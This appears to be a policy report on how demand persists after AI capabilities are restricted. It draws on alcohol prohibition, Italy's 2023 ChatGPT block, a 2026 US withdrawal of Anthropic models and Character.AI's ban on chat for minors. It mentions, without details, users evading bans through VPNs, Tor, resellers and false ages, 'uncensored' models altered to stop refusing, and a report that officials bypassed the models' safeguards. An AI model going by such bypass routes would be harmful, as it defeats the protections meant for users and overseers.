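# Persistent demand as a limit on restricting specific AI capabilities

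## What happens to demand when a product is banned

Persistent demand is demand that remains substantial after a government, company or employer cuts off or restricts the lawful supply of a product. Most of what economists know about it comes from alcohol and illegal drugs. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because people rely on AI systems for company, medical questions and work, and governments and developers have begun to restrict some of those uses.

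A ban removes the lawful supply of a product but not the demand for it. Some people stop using the product, some switch to a lawful substitute, and others keep using it through whatever sellers or workarounds they can find. These proportions matter when judging a ban, because a ban that ends 90 percent of use has a very different effect from one that ends 20 percent, even if the two laws are worded alike.

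### Terms

Leak share is the fraction of a product's earlier use that continues after a ban, by any route. Displacement is the movement of users from a restricted product to another that does a similar job. A person who switches from a banned chatbot to a lawful one adds nothing to the leak share but may still be doing what lawmakers hoped to stop. The leak share can therefore be low even when displacement is high.

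A grey market is supply through sellers whom the maker or the law has not authorised. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to leading American models in China. Other users need no seller because they can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the London defence and security institute RUSI, warns that such models put powerful capabilities out of any developer's control. An uncensored model is an open-weight model altered to stop refusing requests its developer trained it to refuse.

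A companion chatbot is one that a company designs, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship. Shadow AI is workers' use of AI tools their employer has not approved. Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. A chokepoint is a supplier that many sellers depend on and few can replace, such as a payment processor or an app store. A government that cannot find a thousand small sellers can sometimes pressure the one firm that handles their payments.

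In this report, lowercase "prohibition" means a rule that forbids supplying or using a capability, either for everyone or for a whole group of people. "Channelling" means allowing the capability only under supervision, through licences, age limits, design rules, liability or official pilots.

### What a restriction takes away, and from whom

Some restrictions take a whole product away from everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American AI models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. People who had relied on them had to find a substitute or wait.

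Other restrictions ban a product for one group, typically minors, but leave it on sale to everyone else. Banned users do not need a smuggler, since a false birth date or an older sibling's account may be enough. The share of demand that leaks past the ban depends mostly on how good the age assurance is.

A halt on developing the next model is different again, because that model has no users yet. The demand comes from developers who want to build it, investors who expect to profit from it and governments that fear a rival will get there first. There are also fewer possible suppliers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, finds that barriers to entry are high at the frontier, where few organisations can pay for training, but lower and still falling for those who copy and deploy existing capabilities, and that copying multiplies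 the number of relevant actors. A government may therefore have only a handful of firms to deal with if it wants to stop the next model, but a growing number of actors if it wants to take back an existing capability. The number of firms at the frontier may grow too, and according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, international coordination gets harder as development spreads to more countries, because more parties have to agree.

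Demand can mean time spent or willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up in money, effort or risk to keep the service. Companies can observe time spent directly, and it is often the only figure available for a free service. A person can be high on one measure and low on the other. Someone may talk to a free chatbot for three hours a day and drop it as soon as it costs $5 a month, while someone with a worrying symptom may ask one question in a month and gladly pay $50 for the answer. Willingness to pay is the better guide to behaviour under a ban, because a ban works much like a price rise.

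Time spent also matters because a few heavy users can account for most of a product's use, a pattern drug researchers have studied for decades. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, criticise policymakers for measuring success almost entirely by the number of users. For most drugs, a minority of users accounts for most of the quantity consumed and most of the harm, which helps to explain why harm from cocaine stayed high in the United States while the number of users was dropping. If chatbot use follows the same pattern, and the heaviest users are also the keenest to continue, most of the hours spent on chatbots could continue after a ban even if most users stopped.

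### How enforcement raises the price

The standard economic account of a ban is *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), in which Becker, Murphy and Grossman analyze a market where the state forbids production and punishes the producers it catches. Their main example is illegal drugs, but they write that the analysis also covers other bans on goods and services, and restrictions on sales to minors.

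One economic model of a ban assumes a competitive market in which every seller has the same constant cost per unit, so competition pushes the price down to that cost. When the police start catching sellers, selling becomes more expensive and the price rises with it. Buyers may also bear a burden, such as inconvenience or the risk of punishment. The full price to a buyer is the seller's price plus that burden, and people buy less as the full price rises.

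The seller's extra costs come in several parts. Let c be the cost of supplying one unit legally, A the amount per unit that an illegal seller spends on avoiding detection, F the penalty per unit for a seller whom the police catch, and θ the odds of capture (the probability of capture divided by the probability of escape). The illegal price is then

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Suppose that a unit costs $10 to supply legally, that avoidance adds $6, that the police catch one seller in five (odds of 0.25), and that the penalty is $24. The seller has to recover $16 in direct costs, $4 for confiscated goods and $6 for expected penalties, so the price is $26. Besides the cost of hiding, Becker and colleagues count as avoidance the cost of doing business without courts to enforce contracts, and of using less efficient methods because the authorities find them harder to monitor.

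How far consumption falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage change in quantity when the price goes up by 1 percent. Demand is inelastic when ε lies between 0 and −1, so that buyers cut back by proportionally less than the price rises. Total spending on the product changes by

(1 + ε) × the percentage change in cost

If the elasticity of demand is −0.5, a 10 percent rise in cost reduces the quantity sold by about 5 percent and raises total spending by about 5 percent. Competitive sellers only cover their costs on average, so total spending equals the resources that go into the trade. In this case, tougher enforcement reduces consumption but draws more money and labour into illegal supply. If demand is elastic, at −1.5 for example, the same rise in cost reduces the quantity by 15 percent and total spending falls too. Estimates for illegal drugs centre on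 about −0.5. The economists caution that reliable data are scarce and that, for addictive goods, people respond more in the long run than in the short run.

Whether a ban is worth enforcing depends on how strongly demand responds to price and how much use harms other people. That harm makes an extra unit of consumption worth less to society than to the user. If demand is inelastic and the social value of an extra unit is still above zero, a government should spend nothing on enforcement, even if catching sellers costs the state nothing, because enforcement removes units that had some value and raises the total cost of supplying the rest. At an elasticity of −0.5, enforcement is worthwhile only when the harm from use is more than twice what the use is worth to the user. Even at −1.5, leaving the market alone is better if the social value of extra consumption is more than a third of its value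 to the user.

In this analysis, the best tax can raise the price and reduce consumption more than the best-run ban. A seller who pays the tax has no reason to hide, the extra money goes to the state instead of into evasion, and the police only have to make underground selling more expensive than paying the tax. This is the main theoretical argument for channelling. It applies only loosely to licences and design rules, because complying with them uses up real resources, whereas a tax mostly transfers money. The argument also assumes that legalising a product does not make people want it much more, and Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on this is unclear.

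They treat public persuasion separately. Its usefulness does not depend on how elastic demand is, so a campaign that makes people want a product less can be worthwhile even where punishing sellers is not.

AI differs from the economic model in some ways. Many chatbots are free to use, so the burden a ban places on users is mostly effort and risk. The economic model also depends on there being sellers the state can punish. Someone who already has an open-weight model on a home computer doesn't need a seller, so arresting suppliers adds little to that person's effort or risk.

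### Alcohol in the United States, 1920 to 1933

American Prohibition is the best-known test of a national ban on a popular product. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in 1919, the Volstead Act provided for its enforcement, and repeal came on December 5, 1933. According to Becker and colleagues, most legal producers left the industry, and companies better at evading or bribing the police and courts took over supply.

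Illegal sales go unrecorded, so Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* estimates drinking from mortality, mental health and crime statistics. It finds that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of the ban, then rose to about 60 to 70 percent over the next several years, even though the law stayed the same.

Part of that pattern may be due to the economy rather than the law. Boston University's *POV*, in a piece for the centenary of Prohibition, points to the severe recession of 1920 and 1921, after which more people could afford illegal liquor. If that is right, the early figure of 30 percent makes the ban look more effective than it was, and some of the later rise was due more to higher wages than to better smuggling.

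The evidence from after repeal is also hard to interpret. Miron and Zwiebel found that consumption was virtually the same just after Prohibition as in its last years. Perhaps the law was restraining hardly anyone by then, or perhaps more than a decade of it had changed drinking habits in ways that lasted for a while after repeal. Drinking eventually climbed back to about its pre-Prohibition level, though not fully until the 1960s and 1970s, according to Boston University.

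Miron's later paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), concludes that Prohibition had a much smaller effect on drinking, modest and possibly even positive. Miron offers several explanations. Demand may have been fairly inelastic, although many earlier studies had found the opposite. The ban may have made alcohol more attractive, as forbidden fruit. Or it may have failed to raise prices much because black-market suppliers could evade regulations and taxes cheaply, and existing data give this last explanation some support. It would also be the biggest problem for a ban on software, because enforcement works by raising the cost of supply and can't raise it much if evasion is cheap.

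Health records give a somewhat better picture of the ban's effects. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used state-level death rates and found that constitutional Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 percent, while earlier state prohibitions had very little effect. Cirrhosis mainly affects people who drink heavily for years. Because it fell less than total consumption, which dropped by 30 to 40 percent, the data suggest that heavy drinkers cut back less than others did, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different methods. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a historical article, argues that popular opinion on the subject is unusually far from what scholars know. Americans kept drinking, but by most estimates they drank less. Across these studies, estimates of the leak share in the later years range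 from about 60 percent to slightly over 100.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 people value an AI service at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month. The legal price is $10, so the 90 people who value it at more than that use it. The government then bans the service. A reseller charges $26, as in the earlier calculation, and the effort and risk of getting it are equivalent to another $4 for each user. At this combined price of $30, 70 people still use the service, so the leak share is 70/90, or 78 percent.

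Judging the result requires knowing how harmful each kind of use is. MacCoun and Martin define total harm as the average harm per dose times the number of users times the quantity each one consumes. *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011), a debate paper in the journal *Addiction*, also separates harm per unit of use from total harm, and notes that alcohol can be a much larger problem for society than a substance that is worse for the individual. In the example everyone uses the same quantity, so only the number of users and the harm per user matter.

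Suppose 90 lawful users each cause 1 unit of harm a month. The ban makes 20 of them quit and sends the other 70 to sellers who have no safety team and answer to no regulator. Total harm falls only if each grey-market user causes less than 90/70, or about 1.29 units. At 1.5 units each, it rises to 105. Suppose instead that the government permits a supervised version at $15 a month, with safeguards that cut harm to 0.6 units per user. If 80 people use it and 5 stay with unregulated sources at 1.5 units each, total harm is 55.5.

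| Policy (invented figures) | Users | Harm per user | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful sale at $10 | 90 | 1.0 | 90 |
| Ban, grey market no worse than lawful sale | 70 | 1.0 | 70 |
| Ban, grey market more harmful | 70 | 1.5 | 105 |
| Supervised version at $15 | 80 supervised, 5 unregulated | 0.6 and 1.5 | 55.5 |

The supervised version does better here because of the numbers chosen. If supervision only brought harm down to 0.9, and the grey market were no worse than lawful sale had been, the supervised version would produce 77 units of harm and the ban 70. Even with grey-market harm at 1.5, a ban does better than the supervised version's 55.5 units if fewer than 37 people evade it, which would require the remaining sources to cost more than $63 a month. Whether a real ban could make evasion that expensive depends on the product.

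The sum leaves out the benefit users get from the service. Before the ban, the 90 users got $4,050 a month in value beyond what they paid. Afterwards, the 70 who remained got $2,450 beyond what they gave up in money, effort and risk. The 20 who quit lost only $200 of the $1,600 difference, because they valued the service least. The 70 who kept using it lost the other $1,400. Demand was also inelastic, since users gave up $900 a month for the service before the ban and $2,100 after it, counting effort and risk.

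Harm to third parties is missing from the total too. MacCoun and Martin report an earlier exercise that listed nearly 50 categories of drug-related harm and found none that fell on the user alone. In more than half, the harm came mainly from the drug's illegal status or the enforcement of the law. If a ban on an AI service caused similar harms, such as fraud by resellers or theft of users' data, they would belong in the total as well.

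The arithmetic also leaves out the signal that a law sends. A ban may persuade people that a product is dangerous or shameful, so that fewer than 70 will pay the $30. It may also have the forbidden-fruit effect that Miron considered. Allowing a supervised version sends a signal too, and opponents of harm-reduction programmes have long argued that official tolerance encourages use. If permission brought in many new users, the harm to them would offset some of the benefit of low harm per user.

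Some people will reject the whole method. MacCoun and Martin use the example of an imaginary drug that harms no one and gives half an hour of pleasant visions with no lasting effects. A person who would still ban it objects to something other than its consequences. Someone could object to machines that act as friends to children in the same way, and no estimate of leak share would settle the matter for them.

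### When the cost of access keeps falling

In the example, the unregulated sources always cost $30, but with AI that cost tends to fall. If it dropped to $20, 80 people would evade the ban and the leak share would reach 89 percent. At $10, the ban would no longer reduce the number of users, even though the law had not changed.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models how controls on an AI capability can weaken without any change in policy. Each actor weighs the value of the capability against the cost of acquiring it. After a frontier developer has shown that a capability is possible, copying it usually gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and know-how spreads. Each fall in cost brings in actors who previously did not think the capability worth acquiring. This widens the gap between the number of actors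 who want the capability and the number the authorities will tolerate having it, which makes enforcement more burdensome.

Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing raise the cost of acquiring a capability. This deters only actors who value the capability at little more than it costs, while rich and determined actors pay the extra. Sytsma concludes that such tools delay the spread of a capability for a limited time and may not contain it permanently. The delay lasts longer if authorities choose enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Enforcement at chokepoints probably has some of this advantage, since pressuring one payment processor costs about the same whether a hundred or ten thousand sellers use it.

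In Sytsma's framework, a declining control regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Sytsma advises governments to develop downstream safeguards and defences while controls last. These should focus on the specific inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models themselves can no longer be controlled.

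Sytsma wrote about keeping dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy actors, and the framework needs adjusting before it applies well to companionship, medical advice or office work. Where a capability could help someone cause a catastrophe, a leak share of 5 percent might be a disaster, but a ban on companion chatbots that left only 5 percent of earlier use would be a remarkable success compared with alcohol prohibition. The means of enforcement also differ. *The Closing Window* mentions military force as a possible way to disrupt AI development in extreme cases, which nobody would consider for a medical chatbot. The advice about downstream inputs is also hard to apply to these uses. A person who wants to build a weapon with a model's help still has to obtain materials, which the authorities can watch. If a companion chatbot harms a lonely teenager, the harm happens in the conversation,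 and there is no later ingredient to control.

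## Two sudden withdrawals of a general AI model: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

Two sudden withdrawals are a more direct guide than alcohol and drugs to what people do when an AI system disappears. For four weeks in spring 2023, the American company OpenAI blocked its chatbot, ChatGPT, for users in Italy. In June 2026 another American developer, Anthropic, switched off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. Both companies were responding to government orders that came with almost no warning, so users had no time to prepare. This makes the withdrawals natural experiments, in which an outside event creates roughly the conditions a researcher would otherwise have to arrange. Economists have studied the Italian block closely. The American withdrawal is harder to learn from, partly because it affected every customer and so left no comparison group.

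### Italy's order and OpenAI's return

On March 30, 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order limiting OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had taken ChatGPT offline after finding a flaw that let some users see other people's chat histories. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. A later decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), also records that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate personal data and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI offered it only to people over 13.

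The order limited OpenAI's data processing but did not tell it to close the service. According to IRIS Legal Observations, a publication of the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI blocked access in response to that limit. It did so by refusing connections from Italian IP addresses. The company risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide sales.

OpenAI wrote to the authority on April 3 and met its commissioners by video two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures as the terms for a return. OpenAI had until April 30 to carry out seven of them. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, let them correct or erase false information about themselves, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data. It also had to ask users connecting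 from Italy for their age and turn away anyone who admitted to being a minor. A public information campaign was due by May 15, and a plan for verifying users' ages by May 31.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied many of its changes across Europe, including a form for opting out of data processing and a fuller privacy policy. The short prohibition therefore ended in channelling. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, so the authority could set conditions on the service instead of keeping people away from it. The age gate was the weakest condition, at least at first, because it relied on users to give their age truthfully.

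### What happened to Italian programmers

Programmers leave an unusually good record of their work because many of them store code on GitHub, a website that publishes the time and type of every action in a public project. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used this record to follow over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. The paper came out on April 20, while the block was still in force.

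The two economists used a difference-in-differences comparison. They measured how activity changed in Italy after the block, then subtracted the change over the same days in the other countries, which stood in for what would have happened without the block. They looked mainly at releases, which are finished versions of a program that developers make available for others to install. In the first two working days of the block, the chance that an Italian user published a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The sample average was 2.4 percent, so the paper's summary describes this as a drop of "around 50%". Over the next three working days, the difference was close to zero.

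The headline 50 percent drop applies only to releases by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Total activity and two broader counts of code contributions showed no significant change, and users without an affiliation showed no effect on any measure. The number of events is also small. About 960 of the Italian users had an affiliation, so at the average rate they would have recorded around 46 user-days with a release over the two days. Half of that is about 23, and some of the missing releases may have come out later in the week.

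The same paper looked for signs of evasion with a synthetic control, which uses data from other countries to estimate what Italy's figures would have been without the block. It covered searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be connecting from another country, and the use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. On the first working day of the block, Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points above the estimate, and over the week it averaged about 21 points above. The index is scaled within each country and period, so its points are not percentages of all searches. The number of people using Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by roughly 10 percent, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

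These figures show that some Italians looked for a way around the block and that some probably found one. They can't be used to calculate a leak share, because nobody counted how many former ChatGPT users regained access. VPN companies' announcements of surging demand don't provide that count either, since they are marketing and a new subscriber may not have gone on to use ChatGPT.

### The paper that replaced it

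Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They now measured whether a user produced any output on a given day, how often project owners accepted the user's suggested edits, and whether the user closed any "issues" (reported bugs or requests).

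Across all Italian users, the block had no significant effect on output or quality, but the chance of closing an issue on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4 percent. Less experienced users, who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their edits. The gain in output shrank over the following days. Experienced users closed fewer issues, a task the authors classify as more routine, but their output was otherwise about the same. Among people working on the same project, there was also some evidence that experienced Italians produced less than their European colleagues.

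The paper attributes the gains to beginners no longer losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. It cites an analysis of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, in which 52 percent were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Experienced programmers are more likely to catch such mistakes. The paper acknowledges that ChatGPT may also have just been a distraction.

As a check, they reran the analysis as if the block had started a week earlier, when nothing had happened. Most results were close to zero, but the acceptance measure fell for Italian users. Among newer users it fell by about 0.6 points, compared with a gain of 1.2 points after the real block. Because that week is also the baseline for the main comparison, some of the improvement in quality may be a recovery from an unusually poor week.

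The two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest. The first found a drop in releases, which are rare, among users affiliated with an organisation, but no significant change in its broader measures. The second combined releases with more common kinds of output and divided users by the age of their accounts. This larger study does not support the claim that Italian programmers' productivity halved. The figures for VPN searches and Tor are the same in both papers. The first paper's explanation, that output fell because people were busy getting around the block and recovered once they succeeded, remains a guess.

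### A longer look, with the opposite result for beginners

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including the whole block and the month after it. They matched Italian users with similar users in the other two countries and measured output as the total of new projects, code submissions and proposed changes. Italian users' output fell by 6.4 percent during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Their uptake of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 percent, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Output fell most among users with the newest accounts, by 15.2 percent, and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT returned.

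| Study | Users | Compared with | Period | Result for Italian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Up to five working days after the block | Releases down about 50 percent for two days, among affiliated users only |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, June 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant change in overall output; newer users gained, experienced users closed fewer issues |
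| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Output down 6.4 percent; newest users down 15.2 percent |

The earlier paper's short window can't fully explain the disagreement about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that window because software takes weeks to design, write and test, but their own results look much the same when they use only the first week of the block. Counting how much people did, instead of whether they did anything, doesn't resolve it either, because the 2024 paper tried that too and still found gains for newer users. The remaining differences include the comparison countries, the matching and the definition of a beginner, which was the newest quarter of accounts in one study and roughly the newer half in the other. The longer study is better evidence about the block as a whole, but the effect on beginners in the first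 few days is still unsettled.

### How evasion biases the estimates

None of the GitHub studies could see who was using ChatGPT. They compare all Italian programmers, including those who had never tried it and those who got around the block. Let u be the share of programmers who used ChatGPT before the block, v the share of those users who evaded it, and e the loss of output for a user who really lost access. If evading costs nothing, the measured loss is

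M = u(1 − v)e

Suppose that 40 percent of programmers used ChatGPT. If none of them evaded the block, a measured loss of 6.4 percent means that users lost an average of 16 percent of their output. If a quarter evaded it, the rest lost about 21 percent, and if half did, the rest lost 32 percent. Here v is the leak share for programmers, counted in people. The measured loss alone isn't enough to determine v, because a 6.4 percent fall could come from many people losing a modestly useful tool or from a few people losing a very useful one.

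Bonabi and colleagues conclude from this kind of dilution that evasion could only make their estimate too low. But evasion takes time, and Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper blamed the whole drop on the time people spent on it. If evaders lose a share s of their output, the formula becomes

M = u[(1 − v)e + vs]

If half of users evaded the ban and each lost 4 percent, the estimated loss for those who stayed locked out falls from 32 to 28 percent. If users lost more by evading the ban than by going without ChatGPT, the measured loss would overstate the value of access. That seems unlikely over a month but plausible for the first two days.

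Bonabi and colleagues tested for evasion by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had a VPN by then. But Italian search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day and faded over the next three, so the people most eager to evade the block had probably done so by the end of that week. Similar results for the first week and the whole month are therefore weak evidence that evasion was rare.

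Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper lists Claude and Google's Bard among the chatbots that Italians could still use after ChatGPT was withdrawn, but Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. If those dates are right, ChatGPT had no big rival officially open to Italians at the time. The main lawful substitute for programmers was GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. Output fell by 5.2 percent on projects written entirely in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent on projects entirely in unsupported ones. Bonabi and colleagues consider these figures similar and see no sign that programmers switched to Copilot. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap is real.

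All these results concern the models of early 2023 and their first users, since ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy blocked it. If beginners did gain from losing it, the likely reason is that it was unreliable at coding, so the same test with a 2026 model would probably give a different result. Programmers on GitHub are also better than most people at finding a workaround.

### What the block did to firms

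Employees often can't evade a block as easily as someone working alone. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that company networks may forbid VPNs, especially at listed firms with strict security rules. To estimate what the block cost such firms, they sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and compared share prices. Over the four weeks, the more exposed companies underperformed by about 9 percent when compared with European firms of similar size and profitability in the same industry. Smaller and newer companies suffered most. The Italian stock market overall showed no significant change.

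The 9 percent fall is too large to be the value of one month's lost work. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose under 0.6 percent of its value if its profit vanished for a month. Investors must have been reacting to something longer-lasting, most likely the prospect of stricter rules on AI in Italy. The share prices of exposed firms did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which, as Bertomeu and colleagues suggest, fits that explanation. The fall is therefore better evidence of fear of future restrictions than of dependence on ChatGPT in April 2023. In *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), a university news article about the study, Bertomeu criticises the authority for acting without consulting anyone affected. These results support that complaint better than they support a claim about lost productivity.

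The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts. Tools for detecting AI-written text found less use of AI in reports by analysts in Italy during the block. Those analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Detection tools make mistakes, but they come closer to measuring use than anything in the GitHub studies. The results suggest that the block reduced use in at least one profession, even though a VPN could get around it.

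### The American directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter cited national security authorities and demanded that Anthropic suspend access to both models for any foreign national, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

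The directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that the scope of the order left it no other choice. An IP address indicates a user's location, not their citizenship, so a block like the one OpenAI used in Italy would have let through every foreigner in the United States and shut out Americans abroad. Anthropic would have needed to check each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls of that kind.

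The government did not publish the directive, and accounts of its motive differ. Chow mentions reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, traces the restrictions to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On July 1 Zafar reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without ever explaining them and that Anthropic had restored access. Rasser puts the time offline at 18 days. In the Italian case, by contrast, OpenAI had known from a public document which changes would allow it to return.

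### Why the same demand took different routes

ChatGPT kept running during the Italian withdrawal, and users in Italy only had to appear to be somewhere else to reach it. In the American case, Anthropic turned off the models themselves, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A VPN could not restore access, and resellers like those that supply users in China had no working accounts to sell. The leak share was therefore presumably close to zero. Users could still switch to Anthropic's less powerful models, which the order did not cover, to rival American systems or to Chinese open-weight models.

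A user who loses a service can evade the block or switch to the best lawful substitute, and will tend to choose whichever leaves them better off. Suppose an Italian programmer in 2023 valued ChatGPT at $30 a month and the next-best tool at $10. Evading the block was worthwhile if the expense and trouble amounted to less than $20 a month, as they usually would with a VPN. Now suppose a customer in 2026 valued Fable 5 at $100 a month and the best remaining model at $85. That customer had no way to evade the withdrawal and lost $15 a month by switching. These invented numbers illustrate how some users can lose less when one of the strongest models is withdrawn than when a weaker model with few rivals is. The loss would be much larger for anyone whose work needed something only the new models could do.

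This is harder to check against real behaviour than it was in Italy. Difference-in-differences needs a group that kept access, and Anthropic's shutdown was worldwide. Three days of use is also a short baseline, since customers were still trying out the models and few could have come to depend on them. A researcher could compare spending on other models over time between companies that adopted Fable 5 immediately and companies that had not yet done so. But early adopters probably switch models more readily than other customers, so the comparison would tend to overstate how easily people in general can replace a model they have lost.

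## Character.AI's ban on chat for minors

OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew their models because of government orders. In November 2025 another American company, Character Technologies, restricted its service without such an order, though it was under heavy pressure from lawsuits and regulators. It stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with the characters on Character.AI, one of the best-known companion chatbots. Adults could continue, so a teenager who passed as an adult could keep chatting.

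### From the lawsuits to the ban

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022. Users chat with characters created by the company or other users, including celebrities, cartoon figures and self-described therapists. The basic service is free and a subscription costs $9.99 a month, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The Decoder reported that, before the ban, the chief executive put the audience at 20 million monthly users who spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting, nearly as long as people spend on YouTube. Most were in their twenties or younger.

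In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, holding its platform responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that the characters had shown their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. In early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). No court will therefore decide in those cases whether the chatbot caused the harm.

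The company announced the ban on October 29, 2025, with a deadline of November 25. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators as one reason. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character Technologies, affected children. During the transition, minors could chat for two hours a day at first and for less as the deadline approached. If teenagers' use was close to the 80-minute average, the first limit affected only the heaviest users.

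Minors could still make videos and use a new feature called Stories, in which a user picks characters and sets up a scenario for them to act out. Stories replaced a continuing relationship with separate scenes. The company thus combined a ban on chat with a crude form of channelling. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Stories can still depict explicit relationships and violence. If so, the replacement did less to limit such content than to limit attachment.

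Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban was a "good first step" but that the company had not explained how it would verify ages while protecting privacy. She said it had not addressed what would happen to young people who suddenly lost something they had come to depend on. She also objected that the features that create dependence remained in place for adults.

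### What the count of children means

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports, from the company's legal filings, that the service had roughly 12 million monthly users, "including at least 2 million kids", who spent about two hours a day on it. The figure does not show that 2 million children were evading the ban.

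Minors could still use Stories, so children among the monthly users may have been following the rules. The number is also suspiciously close to an older count of accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a notice that state attorneys general sent to the bankruptcy court. Citing Kentucky's complaint, the states said the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by March 13, 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. That count covers only US accounts opened at least eight months before the ban, including any that were no longer used.

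Character.AI's user totals make it less likely that the 2 million are current users whom the company knew to be minors. When the company announced the ban, SiliconANGLE (2025) put minors at about 10 percent of its 20 million users, or about 2 million minors and 18 million adults. If 2 million known minors were still among the 12 million users in October 2026, their number would not have fallen even though they had lost the main feature, while the number of adults would have fallen from about 18 million to 10 million. The 2 million figure is more likely to be the old account total, or an estimate that includes children with false birth dates.

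Even an accurate count of known minors would reveal little about evasion, because a teenager who evades the ban appears in the company's records as an adult. The states told the court that minors had used the service widely from 2022 through 2025 "without adequate age verification", and that the company had probably misclassified many of them as adults. Minors misclassified in this way would not have needed to evade the ban, because it was never applied to them.

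The leak share among minors therefore depends on three quantities. Let d be the share of under-18 users who had given their true age before the ban, r the share of those who later opened an account with a false one, and k the share of minors posing as adults whom the company's age checks catch. If everyone uses the service equally,

leak share = [(1 − d) + dr](1 − k)

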